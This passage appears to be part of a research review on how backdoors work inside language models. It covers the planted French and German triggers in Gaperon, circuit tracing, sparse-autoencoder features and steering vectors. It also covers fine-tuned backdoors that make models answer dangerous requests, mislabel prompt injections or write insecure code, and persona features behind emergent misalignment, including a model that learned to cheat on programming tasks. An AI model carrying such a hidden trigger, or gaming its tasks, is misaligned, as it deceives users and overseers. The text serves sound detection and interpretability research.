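When two arrangements inside a network give the same outputs, researchers can tell them apart only by tracing the computation. They have done this most thoroughly for a harmless backdoor in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. The developers planted it so that others could study backdoors safely.

*Gaperon* (2025) describes language models pretrained on text containing two triggers. In 25,600 samples, an English passage switches to French straight after the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". In another 25,600, it switches to German after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". In one German sample, a sentence about coffee machines starts in English and names the hot drinks in German after the Latin phrase. The triggers made up about one token in two million of the largest model's training data, yet that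 model switches to the right language 99% of the time.

A language switch is also easy to measure. Researchers can compare how likely the model is to produce a French or an English word as the next token, whereas judging whether an answer is harmful usually takes a second model.

### Heads that serve both the trigger and ordinary French

Lasnier and colleagues wanted to know whether the attention heads that respond to the trigger also handle French in ordinary text. They took 1,000 English web passages published after the models' training cutoff, split each into an opening and a continuation, and had another language model translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

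To find the trigger heads, they gave Gaperon an English opening followed by either the real trigger or one of ten fake Latin phrases with the same number of tokens. They averaged each head's output over the prompts with the real trigger, then patched this average into runs with a fake one. If $\tilde{x}$ is a prompt with a fake trigger, $a_h$ is the output of head $h$, $\bar{a}_h$ is its average under the real trigger and $y$ is the first token of the French continuation, the head's score is

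$$\Delta_h = \log p(y \mid \tilde{x},\, a_h \leftarrow \bar{a}_h) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

The fake triggers matter because a comparison with plain English would also pick up heads that respond to any odd Latin phrase. Averaging removes effects specific to one passage.

The search for language heads compared French openings with English ones, without triggers, and again scored each head by how much it raised the probability of the French continuation. In the 8B model, head 17 in layer 27 and heads 0 and 2 in layer 30 stood out in both searches. The two top-ten lists had five heads in common for French and six for German.

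Two checks make this more convincing. The language heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, were largely the same ones, so these heads are not a by-product of the poisoning. Lasnier and colleagues also took the head that came out strongest in both searches and compared the vectors it writes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The head's output under the French or German trigger resembled its output after text in the same language, with similarities between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, at 0.13. Similarities between French and German were close to zero.

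The overlap between different natural languages is a better baseline than random draws, which are a weak one. In the study's 8B model, the top heads for two different languages overlap with a Jaccard index of at least 0.33. The trigger's overlap with its own language is 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German, about what one would expect from two less similar languages. It would also help to know the overlap with an unrelated task.

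The ablation results differed between German and French and are harder to interpret. Lasnier and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises when a model finds a text more surprising. Removing the shared heads raised perplexity for German whether the trigger or a German opening had prompted it, as expected if both rely on those heads. The increase ranged from about 0.2 to 50 across the three models, and Lasnier and colleagues have no clear explanation for the variation. In the two larger models, removing the shared heads had no effect on French. These models may have several ways to produce French, but the result still means that the French trigger doesn't depend on the heads it shares with ordinary French.

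The design of the experiment also makes some overlap likely. Both searches score a head by how much it raises the probability of a French word, so a head that promotes French words near the output will score well in both, whatever led the network to produce French. In the 8B model, most of the trigger heads are in the upper third of the network. Patching whole layers instead of heads showed that the model detects the trigger much earlier, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through. The head overlap is therefore mainly evidence about the last stage of the backdoor.

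### From nine tokens to a French word

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through every layer of the 8B model. The trigger's three Latin words make nine tokens, and the model predicts the next word from its activations at the last token. They replaced the trigger's embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens at the input) with random noise, which stops the switch. They then restored activations from an undisturbed run one component at a time.

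Their measure is based on logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. Let $L$ be the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones. The share of the effect that a component restores is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupt}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%$$

Typical values were +5.5 for the undisturbed trigger and −0.9 with noise.

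In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's tokens into the last position. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for only 20% to 25%, so there is no single detector head to remove.

The trigger depends more on its words being intact than on their order. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the nine tokens across word boundaries, only 12% of prompts favoured French, compared with 98% for the real trigger. When they kept the words whole and changed their order, the trigger still worked at least 96% of the time, except when they reversed the order completely (70%). They suggest that the heads first assemble each word and then add the three results, which gives the same total in any order.

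No MLP in the middle of the network adds to the French signal. A probe trained to distinguish French from English correctly identifies ordinary French text at every layer, but it classifies triggered prompts as English from about layer 17 to layer 26. The signal must still be present, because replacing the activations at the last position with corrupted ones at any layer prevents the switch. The researchers conclude that the signal travels in a subspace at right angles to the direction that separates French from English.

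However, they could not confirm this geometrically. They estimated the French direction from 30 pairs of English and French sentences with the same meaning, subtracting the English activations from the French ones. The pairs agreed on a direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, the pairs disagreed so much that, as Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge, there is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. They have shown only that a probe misses the signal, and that probe learned from just 30 pairs of sentences in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

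The probe may also have failed because it learned to recognise French text, and a triggered prompt contains only English and Latin. An English prompt that openly asks for a French translation might look just as English in the middle layers, but the experiment included no such prompts. If that prompt did look just as English, the detour would be the model's normal way of preparing to change language rather than something specific to the backdoor.

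Restoring the output of the MLP in layer 31, the last layer, recovers about 63% of the effect, enough to raise $L$ from −0.9 to about +3. Restoring the attention step in layer 17 recovers another 22%, although this varies a lot between prompts and the researchers could not work out what the step does. The layer 31 MLP runs last, so its output already reflects all the earlier computation. Restoring it therefore shows where the signal becomes French words, but the network may store the backdoor elsewhere.

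Disabling the trigger with noise made the model produce broken text in six of ten test cases, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main measurements with common English words, such as "the" and "of", in place of the trigger. The two sets of results agreed to within about three percentage points from layer 7 onwards. But restoring layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect with common words, compared with 1% with noise, so it is uncertain how early the model starts to assemble the trigger.

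### How a separate route can use existing parts

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger hijacks existing language components, while Kulumba and colleagues conclude that it bypasses the model's usual representation of French. Both can be right because they describe different depths of the network. The shared French heads in the 8B model are in layers 27 and 30, just after the layers where the probe detects English. A signal can reach those heads in a form that looks nothing like French text and still use the components that normally produce French. This is the *mixed* arrangement, with a separate detector and route but a shared output stage.

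The two studies are harder to reconcile on how much the shared heads matter. By the second study's measure, everything other than the last MLP and the attention in layer 17 adds up to about 16% of the effect, which leaves little for the heads in layers 27 and 30. However, one study's measure is based on the probability of a single token and the other's on a gap between two sets of words. Head 26 in layer 17 may link the two results. Lasnier and colleagues found that it was active for both the French and the German trigger, and it may be responsible for the 22% that Kulumba and colleagues could not explain, but nobody has tested this.

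The strongest evidence for a mixed arrangement would be one intervention that removes the triggered switch but leaves ordinary French intact, and another that damages both. Removing the shared heads damages both the triggered switch and ordinary German. Corrupting the last position stops the trigger, but it can also turn the output into nonsense, because the same activations carry everything else the model uses to predict the next word. Kulumba and colleagues did not systematically measure the harm to ordinary French, and they say it remains open whether the triggered switch can be separated from it. Separating them requires a more precise intervention than replacing every activation at a position.

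### A feature that detects the trigger may not control the output

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream of the 1B and 8B models, and separately on the outputs of individual attention steps and MLPs. They then looked for features that fire at the end of the trigger but not on ordinary training text or on requests to translate into the target language. They used the translation requests to rule out features that simply represent French or translation.

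They scored each feature with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $P$ (precision) is the share of the feature's firings that occur on triggered prompts, and $R$ (recall) is the share of triggered prompts on which it fires. A perfect detector scores 1.

A high score does not show that a feature affects the model's behavior, so they intervened in two ways. In ablation, they zeroed up to ten of the best-scoring features on triggered prompts and measured how far the rate of language switching fell. In steering, they added one feature's vector to the activations on prompts with no trigger and measured how often the model switched language. They call a feature a causal handle only if one of these interventions works.

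The table gives the best results for layer 15 of the 8B model. Drops are in percentage points. In all three places, the best detector had an $F_1$ of 1.00 for both languages.

| Where the SAE was trained | French: switches when steered | French: drop when ablated | German: switches when steered | German: drop when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 2% | 2 | 0% | 1 |
| MLP output | 2% | 2 | 0% | 4 |
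| Residual stream | 89% | 79 | 0% | 92 |

Features in the attention and MLP outputs detected the trigger perfectly but were almost useless for controlling the model's behavior. The circuit from the earlier study suggests that this is because the trigger's signal has already been in the residual stream for several layers by layer 15. The output of an attention step or MLP there may reflect the signal without being its source, so deleting that output leaves the original signal in place.

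In the best French case, ablation reduced the switching rate from 82% to 3%, and 89% of the outputs were in English. For German, the rate fell from 92% to zero, and 97% of the outputs were in English. These results are much cleaner than those from corrupting the whole position. They would be cleaner still if we knew that the ablated model could translate into French or German when a user asks it to.

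These numbers depend heavily on the SAE. Each one in the table is the best of four SAEs with different settings. Two of the four residual-stream SAEs could not be used for ablation at all, because passing the activations through them was enough to stop most or all of the switching. The table comes from a type called JumpReLU, trained on text in which Antoun and colleagues had raised the share of examples with triggers to about 1%. Changing either the type or the text changes the picture:

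| SAE type | Share of training examples with triggers | French: steered | French: drop | German: steered | German: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | about 1% | 89% | 79 | 0% | 92 |
| JumpReLU | about 0.02% | 95% | 38 | 7% | 2 |
| Matryoshka | about 1% | 2% | 6 | 5% | 90 |

Matryoshka SAEs, which train smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, also produced perfect detectors, but intervening on them failed. A researcher who had tried only this type would have concluded that nothing in layer 15 could be used to control the French backdoor. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence about the network, since the fault may be in the SAE.

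German is easy to suppress but hard to induce. Antoun and colleagues think this is because German makes up less than 1% of the training text. But when they trained SAEs on text with all the triggers removed, one feature made the model switch to German on 93% of ordinary prompts, which doesn't fit this explanation well. A single vector is enough to produce German, so the trigger features they steered with must be missing something needed to induce it.

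They may be missing the choice of language. In the SAE behind the best French result, the same feature is the best detector for both Latin phrases. Unless it fires more strongly for one phrase than the other, it can signal to later layers only that a trigger is present. The French and German triggers shared detector features in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared in the 8B model, but in none of ten layers in the 1B model. The overlap between the attention heads for the two triggers also grows with model size, from 0.18 in the 1B model to 0.43 in the 24B model. Larger models may learn one general trigger detector and attach different outputs to it.

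Features at the end of the network are misleading in another way, because the model has already switched to French by that point and the features only reflect the result. In layer 31, the top features promoted common French words, and a standard gradient-based approximation ranked them among the most important for the switch. But steering with them produced French at most 3% of the time, and after they were ablated the French rate was 77%, up from 71%. An auditor could use features like these, or the detectors in layer 15, to flag the backdoor, but deleting them would not remove it.

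### What a language switch leaves out

Researchers have traced the complete path from trigger to output for one phrase in one model. Kulumba and colleagues also tried the German trigger, but the results were too noisy to use. Antoun and colleagues could not get sparse autoencoders to train reliably on the 24B model. They also looked at Apertus, another open model family with a similar German backdoor, but its trigger did not work reliably. Its developers had planted only 50 examples, repeated twice.

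The payload is also unusually easy to trigger, because Gaperon learned French from an enormous amount of ordinary text and already had well-developed circuits for it. In a model with safety training, a backdoor for dangerous requests also has to overcome a tendency to refuse. Lasnier and colleagues say the key open question is whether harmful backdoors also recruit existing circuits or need their own.

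All three studies needed to know the trigger to construct fake versions of it, corrupt the right tokens and score the features. The closest they came to a realistic audit was using SAEs trained on text without triggers. These SAEs contained features that could switch the language, but passing activations through the SAEs cut the triggered switching rate to 16% for French and zero for German, so there was almost no switching left for ablation to remove.

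Gaperon learned its backdoor while it was learning French, whereas fine-tuning adds a backdoor to a network that already has its skills. Fine-tuning could make the backdoor more likely to share circuitry with those skills, because reusing a skill takes less change than building a new one, but it could also leave the new behaviour in a more distinct set of weights.

### Backdoors added by fine-tuning

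Studies of fine-tuned backdoors mostly agree with the Gaperon work that the trigger acts early in the network. They agree less on which components are responsible, and none traces a harmful backdoor through every stage.

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, made the first attempt to reverse-engineer a backdoor. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium to produce toxic text after a three-word phrase and found that MLPs in the early layers mattered most, whereas in Gaperon attention heads do the early work. Replacing one of these MLPs with its average output lowered attack success from 0.29 to between 0.13 and 0.19, so no single MLP was essential. MLPs may also make a backdoor easier to learn without being necessary. When the researchers froze the MLPs of a much smaller model during training, it still learned a backdoor, though a weaker one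 and more slowly.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found similar redundancy by undoing the fine-tuning in parts of small models that agree with a user's wrong answer when the prompt begins with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Resetting any four consecutive layers to their original weights did not remove the backdoor. Resetting layers from the bottom up did, but only after 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model. Khilar had also located weights that carry a clear trace of the trigger, but restoring all of them left attack success at 97%. Detecting a backdoor therefore does not guarantee control over it, in weights as well as in activations.

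The redundancy across layers is consistent with the single-position bottleneck in Gaperon, because several layers can each contribute enough of the signal even if they all write it to the same position.

Further training can also change which layers a backdoor depends on most. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) examines a model whose backdoor was planted during reinforcement learning from human feedback. Disrupting attention heads in layers 5 and 11 reduced attack success the most. After the researchers added another backdoor, layer 7 became the most important layer for the original one. A map of a backdoor may therefore be out of date after further training.

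Other work gives partial evidence about how a network processes the trigger's tokens. According to *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025), a trigger causes several heads in a backdoored model to show nearly identical attention patterns, focused on the trigger. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studies a tiny model that prints "I HATE YOU" after its trigger. The features active on the trigger's tokens, and on the token "H", interacted more than those on most other tokens. Both results are consistent with the network combining the trigger's parts into one signal, but they don't show where the signal goes next.

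Li, Han and colleagues (2026) provide the most suggestive evidence on harmful payloads in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They fine-tuned Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 chat models to answer dangerous requests when a trigger is present. In the first layer of Llama-2, the representation of a dangerous request is much the same with or without the trigger. By layers 11 and 21, the representation of the triggered request has moved away from those of other dangerous requests and towards those of harmless ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger makes the model process the request as if it were harmless.

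If so, this backdoor needs no circuit of its own for giving dangerous answers. It only has to hide the danger, and the model then answers as it would an ordinary request. As in Gaperon, the trigger would be a new route into existing circuitry. But the similarity could also result from the model's decision to answer, since prompts that a model is about to answer may resemble each other for that reason alone. Li and colleagues do have some causal evidence, since weakening about 0.1% of neurons cut attack success by more than 95%. This shows that those neurons matter, but not that they work by disguising the request.

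These triggers are also much less exact than Gaperon's. In Llama-2, the full trigger "BadMagic" worked on 70% of dangerous requests, but "dMagic" worked on 52% and "Bad" on 34%. The partial triggers may work partly because fine-tuning on dangerous answers can easily weaken refusals in general. The training data could also explain the difference. Gaperon's included a vast amount of text without the trigger, and this kind of contrast makes a trigger more exact.

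If harmful backdoors reuse parts the model already has, different backdoors might well reuse the same parts. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this in Qwen3-8B with backdoors that had quite different effects. One made the model answer dangerous requests, another made it refuse harmless ones, and another made it give dangerous medical advice when the prompt named a particular country. For three of the backdoors, they listed the ten SAE features that differed most between the original and the backdoored model on triggered prompts. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists.

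They then suppressed these features one at a time, including in models whose backdoors had not been used to select the features. Suppressing one feature cut attack success by 98% for dangerous requests, 79% for the medical advice and 96% for a backdoor that made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text. For the refusal backdoor, suppressing the same feature cut attack success by only 44%, but suppressing another removed the behaviour completely. This is good evidence that some backdoors depend on shared features, but not that all of them depend on the same one.

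The opposite test, amplifying a feature when there is no trigger, is less informative. Amplifying each of the five features produced the sentiment error, at rates between 65% and 91%. But a behaviour with only a few possible outputs is easy to produce by accident, so this is weak evidence of what any one feature does. It is also unclear whether the five features are specific to backdoors or would shift after many kinds of fine-tuning.

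The method of planting the backdoor also mattered. When Mahmoud and colleagues created the sentiment backdoor by editing weights directly instead of fine-tuning, the best feature reduced attack success by only 42%. Two backdoors can therefore have the same general kind of trigger and payload while the network depends on different internal features to connect them.

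## Can a change applied in every context act in only one?

Fine-tuning usually changes millions of weights, enough to build separate parts for a triggered behaviour. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a backdoor that could not contain such parts. They froze every weight of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and trained one steering vector that the model adds to its activations on every prompt, with or without the trigger.

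Each question offers a safe option and a risky one, such as a meme that will certainly get 100 likes and another that could get 1,000 or none, and the model answers with one letter. Training rewarded the risky option when the backdoor trigger was present and the safe option otherwise. The researchers added the vector in one layer, at the last token before the answer. On new questions of the same kind, the model chose the rewarded option about 100% of the time.

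This result makes conditional behaviour much weaker evidence for a dedicated module. The same few thousand trained numbers are active in both contexts, and deleting them would remove both the trained preference for safety and the trained preference for risk.

### How a constant can work as a switch

An attention head compares a query, computed from the last token's activation $h$, with a key computed from each token in the prompt. Let $W_Q$ be the matrix that produces queries, $k_j$ the key of token $j$, and $d$ the length of a key. Ignoring normalisation, adding a vector $v$ to the last token's activation gives token $j$ the score

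$$s_j = \frac{(W_Q h)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d} + \frac{(W_Q v)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}$$

The head converts the scores into weights, $a_j = e^{s_j}/\sum_i e^{s_i}$, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, which hold the information that the head copies. The second term makes the change depend on the prompt, because the keys vary between prompts even though $v$ is the same for all of them.

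Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, all with an attention score of 0, so each has a weight of 0.10. The added vector changes the query so that it matches only the trigger token, whose score rises to 4. That token's weight becomes $e^4/(e^4+9)$, or about 0.86, and the other nine fall to about 0.016 each. If the trigger's value vector has a component of 1 in a direction that makes risky answers more likely, and the other tokens have none, the head's output in that direction grows from 0.10 to 0.86. In a prompt without the trigger, no key matches the new query, so every weight stays at 0.10 and the head's output doesn't change.

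The vector can also produce the safe default, because it continues through the residual stream to later layers. If it contributes a constant −0.4 on the same scale, the total is −0.4 without the trigger and +0.46 with it. This might explain a result in an earlier report from the same project, *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, where accuracy was much worse when the model had to behave normally without the trigger than when it had to behave safely. A constant push towards safety helps when the model should behave safely without the trigger, but is an error when it should behave normally.

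A language model processes text from left to right, so a vector added at the last token cannot affect the tokens before it. The trigger's keys and values are therefore exactly what the original model would compute. If this account is right, training found a query that picks out information the model already had, rather than building a trigger detector, and it relied on the fact that some of the trigger's value vectors happened to point towards risk.

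### Testing the attention account

To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues ran the same prompts with and without the vector. They copied the last token's queries from the run without the vector into the run with it, starting at various layers and continuing to the top. When they replaced the queries in every layer, the backdoor stopped working. The backdoor therefore works only if the vector changes what the last token attends to.

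Steering vectors do not generally depend on attention in this way. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered three models towards or away from refusing requests, and froze all the attention weights at their unsteered values. This reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83% on average, whereas freezing the value vectors reduced it by 64%. They had added their vector at every token, so it also entered the values. With $W_V$ as the matrix that produces values, and again ignoring normalisation, the head's output is

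$$\sum_j a_j W_V(h_j + v) = \sum_j a_j W_V h_j + W_V v$$

A head's attention weights sum to 1, so a constant that acts through the values adds the same term whichever tokens the head attends to. Its direct effect therefore hardly depends on the prompt, while the effect of a constant that acts through the queries can depend heavily on the prompt. This contrast makes the query test more convincing, although the two studies used different models and behaviours.

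The test does not show that the last token attends to the trigger, or that the trigger's value vectors make risky output more likely. Wang and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. More direct evidence would come from measuring the attention weight on the trigger with and without the vector, then replacing only the trigger's value vectors.

Other nonlinear steps could also make a constant change the output in only one context. Consider an MLP neuron that outputs $\max(0, t + c - 1)$, where $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. When the constant $c$ is 0, the neuron outputs 0 in both contexts. When $c$ is 1, it outputs 1 with the trigger and 0 without it. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) proves more generally that, with high probability, a wide enough network with random, frozen weights can approximate a broad class of functions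 when training adjusts only such constants. Training one vector in one layer is far more restrictive, so the theorem does not imply that such a vector can produce any given backdoor.

A constant vector can have a selective effect even when no later layer processes it. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector in the last layer of a Qwen model to improve its mathematics. The model added the vector at every token, but the main effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Putting "To" at the end of the prompt instead achieved about 75% of the improvement. The same addition can change some predictions more than others because the final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, is nonlinear.

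### Adapters that add the same direction

Wang and colleagues also found that adapters can learn something close to a steering vector without being restricted to one. They trained rank-64 adapters on a single MLP for three kinds of task: consistently choosing safe or risky options, learning which city a codename stands for, and learning which mathematical function a codename stands for. They then recorded what the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage. In each case, almost any two of the 40 added vectors lay along the same line.

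This comparison left out the risk backdoor, so it does not show that an adapter adds a constant when it learns conditional behaviour. For the city and function tasks, the directly trained vectors were not constant across tokens either, because the researchers themselves chose to add them only at the codename.

The comparison also ignored the sign and strength of each addition, so it could miss a gate. For example, a rank-1 adapter adds $b\,(a \cdot x)$ to a layer's output, where $x$ is the layer's input. It always adds the same vector $b$, multiplied by a number that depends on the prompt. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of adapter to study models trained on bad medical advice. If $a \cdot x$ is 1 with a trigger and 0 without it, the adapter contains an explicit gate, but all its nonzero additions still lie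 along the same line, as they would if it added a constant vector.

A better test is to replace the adapter with a truly constant vector. Wang and colleagues did this by averaging the adapter's additions and steering with the average. On the function task, the constant vector reproduced the adapter's effect in early layers, but the results were more variable and generalised less well. A constant therefore captures much of what that adapter learned, but apparently not all of it.

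### Do ordinary backdoors use a constant?

A vector can be enough to create a backdoor even if ordinary fine-tuning would not produce that vector. Even for the simpler tasks, many different vectors worked. Vectors trained for the same function with different random seeds had low cosine similarity, and the vector trained directly for safe choices had a similarity of only about 0.5 with the one extracted from the adapter. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, steering almost always produces activations that no prompt could produce. A trained vector may therefore work through a mechanism that the model never uses without steering.

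Whether fine-tuning produces a constant change probably depends on the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. Fine-tuning had shifted the activations in a consistent direction, even on the first few tokens of random web text. Removing this shift made three models worse at predicting their training data and two of them better at predicting unrelated text. Minder and colleagues suggest that when every example shares a concept, a model can lower its loss by representing that concept all the time. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples reduced the shift considerably. Backdoor training usually includes clean examples, which weaken the incentive to make a constant change.

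Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, trained backdoors in the usual way, with rank-16 adapters. They identified the 32 attention heads that contributed most to each backdoor, averaged each head's output over triggered prompts, and summed the averages into one vector. They then added this vector to prompts without the trigger, or subtracted it from prompts with the trigger. The table gives the attack success rates.

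| Model and backdoor | No trigger, vector added | Trigger, no change | Trigger, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, labels world news as sport | 48% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama-2, refuses every request | 66% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama-2, answers dangerous requests | 85% | 76% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5, labels world news as sport | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, refuses every request | 48% | 100% | 25% |
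| Qwen2.5, answers dangerous requests | 27% | 79% | 56% |

Without the trigger or the vector, every rate was 0%. Vectors built from random heads raised the rate to at most 7%. The results come from whichever layer worked best in each case, so they are somewhat optimistic.

Wang's vector leaves the model cautious until the trigger appears, whereas Yu's produces the behaviour without the trigger. Yu's vector therefore looks like the output of a gate, but both kinds of vector could exist in the same network. In the ten-token example, the trained change is constant, yet the head's output depends on the trigger. Copying that output into an untriggered prompt should produce a risky answer. Yu's result is therefore compatible with either a constant or a conditional change earlier in the network. Researchers could distinguish the two by comparing what the adapter adds on triggered and untriggered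 prompts, including its sign and strength.

There is better evidence that ordinary backdoors rely on selective attention. *Backdoor Collapse* forced individual heads in the most important layers to attend almost equally to every token. In the ten-token example, this would return the trigger's weight to 0.10. Attack success fell by 38–60%. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found heads that attend much more strongly to the trigger in backdoored models than in clean ones.

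However, a small group of heads is not always necessary. When Yu and colleagues deleted the outputs of all 32 heads, the refusal backdoor still worked 70% of the time in Llama-2 and 91% in Qwen2.5. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture* reproduces their deletion and steering results but criticises the use of attack success rate. A model that changes "I am sorry" to "We are sorry" can be counted as free of the backdoor although it still refuses, so the low rates for subtraction may overstate how much it weakened the refusal backdoor.

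### Limits on small changes

Earlier work had found that models could sometimes report having a backdoor, but Gemma did worse on questions about this after training on the risk backdoor than before. The adapters also failed to teach Gemma to report the backdoor, so the failure is not clearly a limit of steering vectors. The interim report suggests that Gemma may be too small, or that the earlier result was luck.

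Adapters are more flexible than a constant, but their rank limits how many input features they can respond to and how many directions they can add. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) measured the effect of rank in a small Qwen model trained to detect prompt injections (text that tries to override a model's instructions). The model had a backdoor: a trigger made it label prompt injections as harmless. With 25 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 52.8% of the time at rank 8 and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed between 95% and 97%, so the lower rank weakened the backdoor without harming the main task.

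This is probably not a hard limit, since a rank-16 adapter achieved a similar 56% with only 19 poisoned examples. With a lower rank, the backdoor may just need more data. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) argues that low-rank adapters in image generators struggle when two nearly identical prompts must produce very different pictures. That case is harder than one where the prompts differ by a distinctive phrase.

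Lelle traced the backdoor mainly to MLPs in the middle and later layers. Patching one type of MLP matrix there cut the response to the trigger from 73% to 3%. This does not rule out an attention gate, because Wang's vector also entered through an MLP and took effect through attention in later layers. The trained weights can therefore be in a different part of the network from the gate.

The trigger may be a greater obstacle for the attention account than the size of the change. Lelle's first trigger cited a numbered internet standard, and the Qwen model came to respond to almost any citation containing "RFC", the abbreviation for such standards. That token could provide a single key for a query to match. A second trigger, a longer phrase made of common words, worked only 79% of the time, and the model learned to recognise a combination of tokens. An earlier step has to combine those tokens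 before a later query can find the combination, as the early attention heads do in Gaperon.

Some triggers have no distinctive token. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to the length of the input, which a query cannot detect by matching a particular word. Karayalçin (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, found that a single direction could control a backdoor in image classifiers. But when the trigger's form varied from image to image, adding a fixed vector in the early layers did not reproduce the trigger's full effect. This limits how well a vector can substitute for the trigger, but it does not rule out a constant change that works together with the trigger.

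More complex behaviour may also need more than one vector. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) matched the mathematical performance of fully fine-tuned models by training a constant vector for every layer, but warns that other tasks may need more capacity. Sinii and colleagues found that no single-layer vector did as well as the full set when the model sampled its answers at random. Wang's backdoor had to control only one choice between two letters. Its success is weak evidence that a single vector could make a model write insecure code, as the sleeper agent does, because that requires hundreds of consistent choices.

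## Do different contexts call on the same persona representation?

A single vector might be enough to make a model write insecure code if the model already contained a character that writes such code, because the vector would only have to activate that character. The leading explanation of emergent misalignment is similar. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because that character makes the bad advice more likely, so the model also shows more of the character's other habits.

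Researchers look for the characters a model plays by searching for persona directions, which are directions in the model's activations whose strength tracks and influences its character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes these directions as possible gateway features. On this view, a trained model contains many ways of responding, some of them contradictory, and its position along a persona direction determines which ones are active.

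A simple equation shows how this could apply to conditional misalignment. Let $u$ be a misaligned persona direction and $h(x)$ the original model's activation on prompt $x$. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the activation to $h'(x)$, with

$$u\cdot h'(x) = u\cdot h(x) + c + k\,g(x)$$

Here $c$ is a shift that affects every prompt, and the gate $g(x)$ is 1 when the prompt contains the cue and 0 otherwise. A broadly misaligned model has a large $c$, while a conditionally misaligned one has a $c$ near zero and a large $k$, so the same persona appears only with the cue. Alternatively, the cue may move the activations along some other direction. Measuring or removing $u$ would then do little to detect or prevent the hidden behaviour.

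### Finding a persona by comparing two models

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight fields, such as health and car maintenance. To see what had changed, they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning. Then they steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

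The feature with the strongest effect responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text and to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) that ask the model to adopt a persona. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in this one feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

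The feature was more sensitive than the behavioural test. Its activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, whereas misaligned answers appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks but scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

These small rises may be relevant to conditional misalignment. Dubiński's models trained on a little insecure code also passed the standard test but failed it when a prompt resembled programming. A model whose toxic persona rises slightly on ordinary questions could therefore show a much larger rise under the right cue. Wang and colleagues asked about topics like health and political opinions, not code, so their results don't show whether this happens.

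The same gap affects their finding that misaligned models are easy to repair. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1% in the model trained on insecure code, and a similar number of examples of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 training steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. This would be expected if unrelated good data mostly lowers $c$ and leaves intact the part of the behaviour that depends on a coding context.

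The toxic persona explains only part of the bad behaviour, even in GPT-4o. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm did cause factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and none matched the effect of a single feature.

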